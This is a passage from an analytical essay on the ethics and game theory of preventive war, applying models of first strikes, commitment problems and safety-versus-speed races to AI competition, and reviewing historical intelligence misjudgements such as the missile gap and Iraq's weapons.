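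A government that expects an attack years from now has time to try diplomacy, sanctions, inspections, better defences or deterrence, so it is hard to show that only force would work. Brookings' *Preventive war a useful tool* concedes that diplomacy and economic pressure are often sufficient, but argues that limited military action will sometimes be the only effective measure. One of its examples is stopping a state before it has made enough fissile material for nuclear weapons. It calls that threat "imminent", although an attack at that stage could still be years away.

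Some defenders of prevention therefore accept a narrower kind. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) would abandon unilateral wars to change a regime but keep the option of using force for purposes such as killing terrorists or preventing weapons proliferation. A small strike is easier to justify than an invasion if it works and stays small, but its defenders have to include the risk that it fails or escalates, as in the calculation above.

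The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is an intermediate case. The United States stopped ships on the high seas to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba, though no attack was imminent. Dipert counts the blockade as a preventive act of war and notes that most people approve of it. He is not sure that it was justified, because the Soviets could be deterred and the United States had not exhausted diplomacy. The United States later offered to withdraw similar missiles from Turkey.

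### Liability before any wrong is done

Someone who attacks another person without justification makes himself liable to defensive force. Preventive war is harder to justify because its targets have not attacked anyone. Jeff McMahan, in *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, says that if they are not liable, the only serious justification left is that killing them averts a much greater evil. He thinks this justification would seldom if ever succeed, because the deaths the war causes are nearly certain while the deaths it might prevent are speculative. After discounting for that uncertainty, only near-apocalyptic harms would be large enough to justify the war.

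This makes the calculation of expected deaths incomplete. If the attacker deliberately kills 5,000 people who are not liable, the strike must be expected to save substantially more than 5,000 to be justified.

But McMahan argues that people can become liable before they commit any violence. A man who plans a murder, or even seriously considers one, has already raised his victim's risk of being killed. If killing him now were the only way to remove that risk, McMahan thinks he should bear the harm rather than the innocent victim. The same reasoning applies to political leaders who plan a war of aggression. But a preventive war mostly kills soldiers, who may be at home on their bases and know nothing of the plan.

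Traditional just-war theorists usually hold that soldiers are legitimate targets because they pose a threat, but these soldiers, on their bases in peacetime, pose none. If belonging to the army were enough to make someone a legitimate target, a foreign soldier acting on orders could walk onto a base in peacetime and shoot someone in uniform without wronging him. Limiting the rule to wartime doesn't solve the problem, because a government could then make sleeping soldiers legitimate targets simply by calling its surprise attack the start of a war.

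McMahan proposes that soldiers can be liable to preventive attack when:

- they chose to join the military, even if under some pressure;
- they would fight if ordered to;
- their government will soon order them to fight an unjust war unless somebody prevents it.

He compares them to a careful driver whose car veers towards a pedestrian because of a freak event. He thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver in self-defence, because the driver chose an activity that carried a small risk to others. Soldiers likewise know when they enlist that their government might order them into an unjust war.

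One objection is that this makes liability a matter of bad luck. Two soldiers in different countries may have enlisted for the same good reasons, but only one has a government secretly planning aggression. McMahan answers that bad luck alone does not make a soldier liable, since the soldier must also have chosen to join and be disposed to obey. He admits that some people think the careful driver is not liable either, and this answer will not satisfy them. He treats the deaths of soldiers who would have refused to fight much like the deaths of civilians near a military target, which may be permissible if they are unintended, unavoidable and proportionate.

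His account covers fewer wars than it first seems to. The conditions require that the rival's government be planning an unjust war, so a rival that is only growing stronger doesn't meet them. They also depend on the facts rather than on what the attacker reasonably believes. If the intelligence was wrong and there was no such plan, the soldiers were not liable to attack.

### Why a general permission is dangerous

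Even if one preventive war were justified, a rule that allowed such wars might do more harm than good. Luban tests a rule by asking what would happen if most states followed it most of the time. He thinks a rule generally permitting preventive war would make war a routine part of politics, because states would fight over arms programmes, alliances and troop deployments. Kissinger himself warned in 2002 against making prevention a universal principle, and Luban notes that such a principle would entitle India and Pakistan to attack each other. Decisions about war would also depend on estimates that reasonable people disagree about and that fear makes less reliable. Governments could also use the rule as a pretext, but Luban gives this less weight because his other objections hold even if every government is honest.

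Preventive action also faces the symmetry objection. Suppose that state A is building up its forces and state B believes that growing capability justifies a strike. A knows this, so it now has a reason to strike B first, even if it never meant to attack. B can foresee that reasoning and has a further reason to hurry. The economist Thomas Schelling described this reciprocal fear during the Cold War, and Shue applies it to preventive war. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, lists among the reasons for a strict legal rule the risk that states would otherwise pre-empt each other's pre-emptive acts. When states generally accept that nobody may strike first, each side expects the other to wait, which makes it safer to wait.

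Defenders of preventive action can reply that the two sides are not morally alike if only one plans aggression. That is true, but the danger remains, because most governments believe their own aims are defensive, and a target reacts to the attack it expects whether or not the attacker has a just cause.

Shue accepts one exception, for opponents he calls predatory, who will attack as soon as they can whatever anyone else does. Threatening them gives them no new reason to attack, though he warns that it could still make them desperate. He also insists that the threat must clearly identify its targets, because a vague one gives peaceful governments a reason to strike first. Dipert prefers to leave the conditions unspecified, since an enemy who knew them could arm up to the limit. He thinks that renouncing prevention altogether would encourage the worst regimes, but he grants that a state should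 renounce it if every serious adversary can be deterred. They therefore disagree largely about how many adversaries cannot be deterred, and the Soviet case is a reason not to assume that a hostile government is one of them.

### Rogue states and accountable institutions

Luban would permit prevention against what he calls rogue states, which are marked by militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing capacity to threaten others. He argues that an attack by such a state can be so probable that it counts as imminent whatever its date, and gives 80 per cent as an example of the probability required. He does not let a government reach that figure by adding up small risks over many years. At 10 per cent a year, the chance of an attack passes 80 per cent after a little over 15 years (it is 1 − 0.9^N within N years), but a rival with a 10 per cent chance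 of attacking in a given year probably doesn't intend to attack.

Luban also requires that the danger be an armed attack that threatens people's basic rights, because a right to act against economic threats would have justified Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. He allows only the likely victim to strike. He thinks Saddam Hussein's Iraq qualified as a rogue state, but that its likely victims were Iran or perhaps Israel, so the exception did not cover the American and British invasion. Shue describes Luban as largely defending the Bush administration's policy, which seems unfair given how much of that policy these limits exclude.

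*Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, 2005) also models the use of force against "rogue" states and argues that a wider right of self-defence may be proper under certain conditions. Any such exception is weak because the government that wants to attack will usually decide which states count as rogue. Shue cites John Bolton, then a senior American official, who said in 2003 that whether Iraq had actually possessed the weapons "isn't really the issue" and pointed to the scientists it employed. Shue guesses that at least half the world's governments employ scientists who could build nuclear weapons.

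Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane tried to solve this problem with institutions in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). Under their proposal, a state that wanted to act preventively would first present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an impartial inquiry afterwards. If the inquiry found the state's claims unjustified, the state would face penalties, such as compensation. If it found them justified, governments that had opposed the action would share its costs. Buchanan and Keohane also considered letting a coalition of democracies authorise force under the same rules, to deal with the Security Council veto. Banta (2018) counts this among the most sophisticated proposals for preventive war, because it gives equal moral weight to people in the target country.

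The proposal gives a government a reason not to exaggerate, unlike a rule that relies on good faith. But the penalties would have to bind powerful states, which have little reason to accept them. *The "Bush Doctrine"* points out that states have fought dozens or even hundreds of wars without the Security Council's permission. A public hearing could also warn the target or reveal how the evidence was obtained. These practical difficulties are serious, but secrecy also makes it harder for anyone else to check the case for war.

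### Conditions for limited prevention

Defenders of limited prevention do not all adopt the same test, but the main accounts support most of these conditions:

- The expected harm is a grave and unjust attack on people, rather than the loss of wealth or influence.
- The adversary's plans or record show that it intends to attack. Growing capability alone is not enough.
- The evidence is close to certain and comes from sources that have been reliable before.
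- Waiting would seriously increase the danger, and no milder measure would work.
- The expected harm from acting, including the risk of a wider war, is proportionate to the harm averted.
- The attacker aims only at people who are liable, and harms others only as an unavoidable and proportionate side effect.

The moral arguments differ most over who may decide to take preventive action. Luban leaves the decision to the threatened state and excludes third parties, while Buchanan and Keohane require a state to justify itself to others before and after it acts. Dipert does not require the Security Council's approval, but he thinks a government that cannot persuade its friends should doubt its own evidence.

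## Why competition rewards acting early

A government may act early without a moral case for doing so, because waiting looks worse. Economists and political scientists have modelled several situations in which two sides act early for this reason even though both would prefer peace or caution. Most of the older models concern nuclear weapons or European wars, while more recent ones concern AI. The models describe incentives, and a government that follows those incentives may be acting rationally but still be morally wrong.

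### Fear of a first strike

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, uses a burglary to show how fear of being attacked can lead someone to attack first. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

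Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state loses nothing if there is peace, 20 if it starts a war, and 100 if its rival starts one. Its average loss from waiting is 100 times the chance that the rival attacks, so it does better to strike first once that chance passes 20 per cent. Two states that each put the other's chance of attacking at 10 per cent should both wait. But each may worry that the other is more nervous than it seems, raise its estimate, and then worry that the other has done the same. Both estimates could pass 20 per cent even though neither state has changed its aims. Schelling called this a "multiplier" effect and asked whether it could trap two rational players who understood their situation.

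Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), doubts that a spiral of mutual fear could lead to war if each state prefers peace as long as the other keeps it, because the two governments should be able to settle the matter by talking. He also cites the political scientist Robert Powell, who argued that no such spiral arises between rational adversaries. False alarms, or leaders who don't believe what they hear, could still cause one, and both are plausible in a crisis.

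Fearon's two gunslingers both prefer living in peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Talking would not help, because neither could trust the other's promise not to shoot. No sheriff would enforce it, and neither man could punish a broken promise if he were dead.

States are in this position when attacking first greatly improves their chance of winning. Suppose two states are dividing territory worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.15. If a state wins with probability 0.6 when it attacks and 0.4 when it defends, it will accept any share of at least 0.45, its expected gain from attacking, and the territory can be divided so that both get that much. If the attacker's chance rises to 0.7, each state needs at least 0.55, and no division can satisfy both.

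Fearon thinks such an extreme case is rare. Even in July 1914, when European leaders overestimated the value of striking first, they did not conclude that this made war unavoidable. They had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He concludes that first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle, because they leave fewer bargains that both sides would keep.

### The security dilemma

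In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. The state may end up no safer than when it began, even if nobody wanted a war. Robert Jervis, who gave the standard account in 1978, argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether other states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

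If attacking is easier than defending, a state has to be able to strike in order to protect itself, and whoever starts a war can hope to win it quickly. Two neighbours can both strengthen their borders without much alarming each other if defending is easier. It also helps if defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, because a government that wants only to be safe can then show that it has no plans to invade by buying fortifications instead of tanks. When the weapons look the same, peaceful and aggressive governments make the same purchases, and a cautious neighbour has to assume the worst.

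| | Others can tell defence from attack | Others cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Defending is easier** | States can be safe and show that they are peaceful | States alarm each other, but all can still be fairly safe |
| **Attacking is easier** | Aggression may pay, but its preparation gives warning | Peaceful states arm like aggressors and fear delay |

AI used in cyber operations arguably belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. A model that finds flaws in software lets its owner repair its own systems or break into a rival's, and the rival cannot tell which the owner intends. It is less clear that attacking is easier than defending. A defender with the same model could fix the flaws before anyone exploited them, if it got the model early enough and worked quickly. But the need to get the model early also gives both sides a reason to want it first.

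Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their essay for Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. A state would refuse to admit inspectors because verifying limits on military AI would expose too many of its military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies adopt standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military systems recognisable. This would only partly solve Jervis's problem, because a recognisably military system can still be used for either defence or attack.

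In her own essay in the collection, Sarah Kreps attributes most of the danger to the long period before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could therefore be safer. Her argument seems to depend more on transparency than on speed, but racing governments have good reasons to hide their progress.

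### A rising power's promises

Fearon considers preventive motives more common and important in practice than pre-emptive ones. He attributes preventive war to the rising power's commitment problem, which a two-period model is enough to show.

In each period, a rising state and a declining state divide a prize worth 1. The declining state would win a war in the first period with probability p, and a war in the second with a lower probability q. The winner takes the whole prize from then on. The declining state loses c from fighting, whenever the war happens.

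If the declining state fights now, it expects 2p − c, because victory brings it the whole prize twice. If it waits, the most that the rising state can give it in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period, the rising state need offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is q − c. So the declining state fights now if

2p − c > 1 + q − c.

The cost cancels from both sides, leaving 2p > 1 + q. Suppose the declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning today.

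| Chance of winning later (q) | Value of fighting now | Highest value of waiting | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 − c | 1.2 − c | War |
| 0.5 | 1.4 − c | 1.5 − c | A deal is possible |

When q is 0.5, the rising state has to give up at least 0.9 of the first prize to keep the peace. When q is 0.2, even giving up all of it is not enough.

The war is wasteful for both states. Suppose q is 0.2 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The declining state expects 1.3 from fighting now, and the rising state expects 0.5. Both would prefer a 70–30 split in both periods, which would give them 1.4 and 0.6. But the declining state knows that once the second period begins, nobody can stop the rising state from cutting the declining state's share from 0.7 to 0.1.

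According to Fearon, the declining state here fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than an attack. Neither side has misjudged the other, so better intelligence about the rival's intentions would not help. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, even if it never attacked either country. Fearon explains the 1991 Gulf War similarly. An Iraq that controlled much of the region's oil would have had a great deal of bargaining power over the United States, even though it would not have invaded.

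Such a war would fail most of the moral tests for prevention. Luban and McMahan require that the rival be planning unjust violence or likely to commit it, whereas the declining state in the model fights to avoid a worse bargain. Bessent's claim that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI could refer to either an attack or a loss of influence.

Fearon notes that the rising state may gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, since this can prevent an attack. European powers once did something similar when they let their rivals take compensating territory. The leader in AI might share the technology for the same reason, but only if the recipient could be sure of keeping what it received.

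### How well the simple version holds up

The cost of war cancels out only if it is smaller than q. The rising state cannot take more than the whole prize, so the declining state's second share cannot fall below zero, and waiting can always be worth as much as 1. With p at 0.7 and q at 0.2, a war that costs the declining state more than 0.4 is therefore not worth starting. This exception is important for nuclear powers.

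Fearon's own model runs for an unlimited number of periods. The rising state makes a demand in each one, and both states count each later period at a fraction δ of the one before. Writing p₁ and p₂ for the rising state's chances of winning now and later, he finds that the declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

As the states grow more patient, δ approaches 1 and the cost term disappears, which agrees with the two-period version. But the case that produced a deal, in which the rising state's chance goes from 0.3 to 0.5, now produces a war. If δ is 0.9 and the war costs as much as one period's prize, the left side is 0.15 and the right side is 0.01. In the two-period version, the first prize is half of everything at stake, so it can compensate for a weaker future. Over many periods, it is too small. The two-period version therefore understates how easily a lasting shift in power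 could lead to war.

The cost of fighting matters much more in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) than in Fearon's model. Powell assumes that a war destroys a fraction d of every later prize and that the declining state makes the offers. If both states are patient enough, the declining state fights whenever Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning. A fall from 0.7 to 0.2 leads to war if fighting would destroy less than a third of each later prize. For a fall from 0.7 to 0.5, the limit is a sixth. Powell's model is a better guide to nuclear powers than Fearon's, which treats the cost as one-off, because a nuclear war would ruin much of what the winner hoped to gain.

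Powell also shows that first-strike advantages work through the same mechanism. A state that decides not to attack gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power. In general, bargaining fails when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the surplus the two sides gain by not fighting.

The same condition applies when states bargain over a source of power, such as the Golan Heights. Powell reports Fearon's finding that the states never fight if each small concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, but that war becomes possible when one more concession shifts it sharply. Advanced chips are also a source of power, so a government deciding whether to sell them has to judge whether a rival's capability would grow steadily or jump at some threshold, such as AI that can build its own successors.

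Powell describes a separate reason for attacking early. A state may prefer fighting one war to paying indefinitely for the forces needed to deter a rival.

Expecting superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage amounts to setting q close to zero. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of "pre-emptive war" before one state develops it. Under the strict definitions, such a war would usually be preventive rather than pre-emptive.

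Fearon himself does not draw this conclusion, because he doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, he suggests that a state without AGI could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle small nuclear devices into an adversary's cities in advance. If he is right, the shift in power is much smaller than the forum essay's argument requires. He admits that he has no answer if AGI could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, but adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems then.

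### Trading safety for speed

Most competitors in AI are speeding up their work rather than preparing to attack anyone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model what this does to safety when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model has five variables:

- **The number of teams**, n.
- **Capability.** Each team draws a random number between 0 and μ.
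- **The importance of capability**, μ. When μ is high, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains a team little.
- **Safety**, s, which each team chooses between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- **Enmity**, e, which runs from 0 to 1. At 0, a team does not mind who succeeds. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

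Taking slightly less care therefore improves a team's chance of beating the others, but makes a disaster more likely if it wins. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. Below that limit, adding teams or increasing enmity reduces safety.

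Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
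| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When teams know every team's capability, the leader can take full precautions if it is far ahead, but a close rival pushes it to cut corners. When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the risks, so a disaster becomes likely if all the teams turn out to be weak.

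More teams generally make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because at least one team is likely to be strong and careful. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. Outside this case, Armstrong and colleagues favour merging teams and building trust between them.

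Their result about information concerns a different danger from Kreps's case for transparency, so the two need not conflict. Knowing how close a rival is may keep a government from launching a mistaken attack, but it may also lead the government's own laboratories to skip a safety test. Openness about safety practices would be less likely than openness about capabilities to make laboratories skip tests.

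The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. In the model, a team can gain speed only by giving up safety, whereas a real developer can also buy more chips or hire better engineers. The model also assumes that every team has the same level of enmity (e) and that the race happens only once. It is more useful for showing that hostility adds to the danger even if it changes nothing about the technology. An official raises e by persuading developers that a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe.

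### Two versions of the race

Whether a government should hold back depends partly on what it thinks its rival will do. Suppose two governments each choose whether to accelerate or restrain AI development. The tables below give one government's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival accelerates |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Accelerate** | 10 | 3 |
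| **Restrain** | 6 | 0 |

Here, each government does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, because it gets 10 instead of 6 if the rival holds back and 3 instead of 0 if the rival accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 3, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. A promise to hold back doesn't help unless there is a penalty for breaking it.

| Assurance game | Rival restrains | Rival accelerates |
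|---|---:|---:|
| **Accelerate** | 5 | 3 |
| **Restrain** | 6 | 0 |

Only one number has changed, but a government now prefers to restrain if its rival does, so mutual restraint is stable once both expect it. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because neither government wants to be left behind. If the rival will restrain with probability r, the expected payoff is 6r from restraining and 3 + 2r from accelerating, so a government needs to be more than 75 per cent confident in its rival before it restrains. Inspections could provide that confidence. They would not lead to restraint in the prisoner's dilemma, where a government does better by accelerating even if it knows its rival will restrain.

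Beliefs about catastrophe can turn one game into the other. Suppose that accelerating alone is worth 10 if all goes well and nothing if it ends in catastrophe. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent values accelerating alone at 5, as in the assurance game. The game changes at 40 per cent, where accelerating alone is worth 6, the same as mutual restraint. If catastrophe is far worse than losing the race, and is valued at −90 instead of zero, the game changes at only 4 per cent.

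A catastrophe would also harm the side left behind. So if a rival is already accelerating and joining the race adds no further risk, accelerating is still the better response.

If one government has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, it will accelerate, and its rival will then accelerate too, even if the rival's own payoffs are those of the assurance game. Persuading only one government that AI is dangerous may therefore change very little. Among the American arguments from the autumn of 2026, Johnson's argument against a moratorium is compatible with either game, while Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" suggests the prisoner's dilemma.

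Another forum essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, similarly distinguishes building nuclear weapons from using them. It treats building them as a possible prisoner's dilemma, because a state that builds them alone can take something from its rival. Using them under mutual assured destruction is closer to an assurance game, or stag hunt, because each side prefers peace if the other keeps it.

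### RAND's models of the AGI race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives both games from a few assumptions. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country gets A and the other gets B. If they choose the same speed, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by k (c in the study), which covers harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

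The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > k.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If the shared cost is larger than that, the countries face a coordination game with two stable outcomes, like the assurance game above. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, a country expects to gain 20 by accelerating alone. A shared cost of 10 then produces a prisoner's dilemma, and a shared cost of 30 produces a coordination game.

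The study then lets the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. They earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. If each country sticks to one speed throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − k] < C − F.

Here p is the chance that AGI does *not* arrive in a given round, C is a country's interim return when both restrain, and F is its return when it accelerates alone. In the example with a shared cost of 10, C has to exceed F by about 1.1 if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, and by 10 if the chance is 50 per cent. Restraint is therefore hardest to sustain when governments think AGI is close, which is also when many of them would most want restraint.

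C seems unlikely to exceed F, since a country that accelerates alone would normally expect better products in the meantime. A more promising strategy is for both countries to hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. This works if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and both countries do better in the meantime under mutual restraint than under mutual acceleration. But a country can punish its rival for accelerating only if it can detect the acceleration, so Abraham and colleagues make verification a condition for cooperation.

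The paper lists many limits to its model. In the model, the two countries are identical and hold the same beliefs about risk and reward, and governments direct their companies. The model also leaves out any advantage to coming second, such as copying the leader cheaply.

The most important assumption may be that one accelerating country causes the whole shared cost. Under that assumption, a country adds no danger by joining a race that has already begun, so it always prefers to join. This can change if its own acceleration adds to the risk. In the example, a country gains 20 by joining a racing rival, before counting any added risk. If joining also raises the expected shared cost by more than 20, the country does better to hold back even while its rival races.

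In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also models the United States and China as two players in a prisoner's dilemma, but his starting point is harsher. In his basic game, the dominant result is that the two countries sabotage each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage will restrain both sides, but in this game both sides carry it out and growth suffers. Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable.

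Unlike Root, Abraham and her co-authors find that repeated play can support restraint. Repetition lets a country punish a rival that breaks an agreement, but it also gives a country more chances to gain a lead, so its effect depends on the payoffs. In both studies, cooperation is possible if the shared danger is great enough. Root adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) and the spread of dangerous systems. These risks could give the two governments a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation.

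## How claims that a rival is ahead have held up

Anyone who applies these models has to estimate what the rival can do and what it wants. Governments usually do this from poor evidence and learn much later how accurate the estimate was. In three well-known cases officials overestimated the threat, and in a fourth they underestimated it.

### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Germany also had some of the world's best physicists, uranium from Czech mines and, from 1940, a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway. Refugee scientists in Britain and the United States feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first, and their fear was a major reason for the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built one.

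The Germans had largely given up on building a bomb by the time the American programme was properly under way. In 1942 army officials and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they continued the work only as modest research. By early 1944 British intelligence officers doubted that Germany had a large programme, but the Americans wanted proof. Alsos, an American mission that followed the advancing armies, found it in Strasbourg in November 1944, in papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker which showed that Germany had not even built a working reactor.

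Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he explained that he had wanted the Allies to have a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. When he learned in late 1944 that there would be no German bomb, he asked to leave. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. When he asked colleagues why they were staying, most often they cited scientific curiosity. Others hoped that the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. He also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

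The fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first was reasonable, given what anyone outside Germany could know in 1939. But almost nobody reconsidered the Manhattan Project when that fear proved wrong, because by then the project served other purposes.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. Many American officials and journalists concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

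| Date | American intelligence estimate of Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 possible in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers in place |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers in place |
| Later evidence | About four launch pads in place in 1961 |

The 1958 figures were estimates of how many missiles Soviet industry could build if Soviet leaders chose to. American U-2 spy planes had found no deployed missiles, but they had covered only part of the Soviet Union, so people who believed in the missile gap could assume the missiles were elsewhere. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the United States was ahead.

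The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles of its own, gave higher estimates of Soviet strength than the Army and Navy. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged belief in a Soviet lead by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, because he wanted the Americans to think him stronger than he was. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap but could not explain why in public without revealing the U-2 flights. The Kennedy administration learned in its first year that the Soviet Union was not ahead, but still went on to build a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

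### Iraq before 2003

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear claim, and Energy Department specialists thought the aluminium tubes offered as evidence were probably not for enriching uranium. Much of the evidence that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from "Curveball", an Iraqi defector in Germany who admitted in 2011 that he had made up his story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

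UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, carried out more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no militarily significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons, though Saddam hoped to resume work once sanctions ended. A presidential commission found in 2005 that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

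After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than Western governments had thought, and Iraq admitted the full extent of its biological programme only after a senior official defected in 1995. Analysts who remembered these underestimates later treated missing evidence of weapons as a sign of successful concealment. Saddam encouraged this mistake because he wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons.

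### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no provision for inspections, and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. A supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, did much of the work. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, on agents that included anthrax, plague and smallpox.

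In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible in the 1980s but later led the team that disproved it. The United States had damaged its credibility in 1981 by accusing the Soviets of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia, based on evidence that Meselson and others identified as bee droppings.

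Western governments suspected that the Soviets were breaking the convention but had little idea of the scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The Soviets may have misjudged the Americans too. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, has argued that American double agents fed Moscow false reports of a secret programme, which may have encouraged the Soviets to expand theirs.

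### What produced the errors

These four cases, three overestimates and one underestimate, are famous because the mistakes were large. They are therefore more useful for showing how the mistakes came about than for estimating how often governments exaggerate.

The missile gap claim came from worst-case inference. Analysts estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build, then treated that as the number the United States should expect to face. Defence planners may sensibly prepare for the worst case, but it is not necessarily the most likely one, and politicians who repeat the number tend to drop that distinction.

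Some sources had reason to overstate a rival's strength, and others to understate it. The Air Force wanted a larger budget and Curveball wanted a war, while those who had worked for the ban on biological weapons had reason to hope that it was holding. Khrushchev and Saddam exaggerated their own strength to deter an attack, so even a rival's boasts are weak evidence.

Secrecy can hide a large programme or the lack of one. Inspections could have helped most in the Soviet biological weapons case, where none took place. They did help in Iraq, but governments that had already made up their minds discounted the inspectors' reports.

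### What China wants from AI

Claims about Chinese AI are hard to judge for the same reason the missile estimates were. China clearly has the talent and industry to pursue AGI, but people disagree about whether its leaders have decided to. The main document is the 15th Five-Year Plan, the government's blueprint for 2026–30, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026. It says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* describes this as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document.

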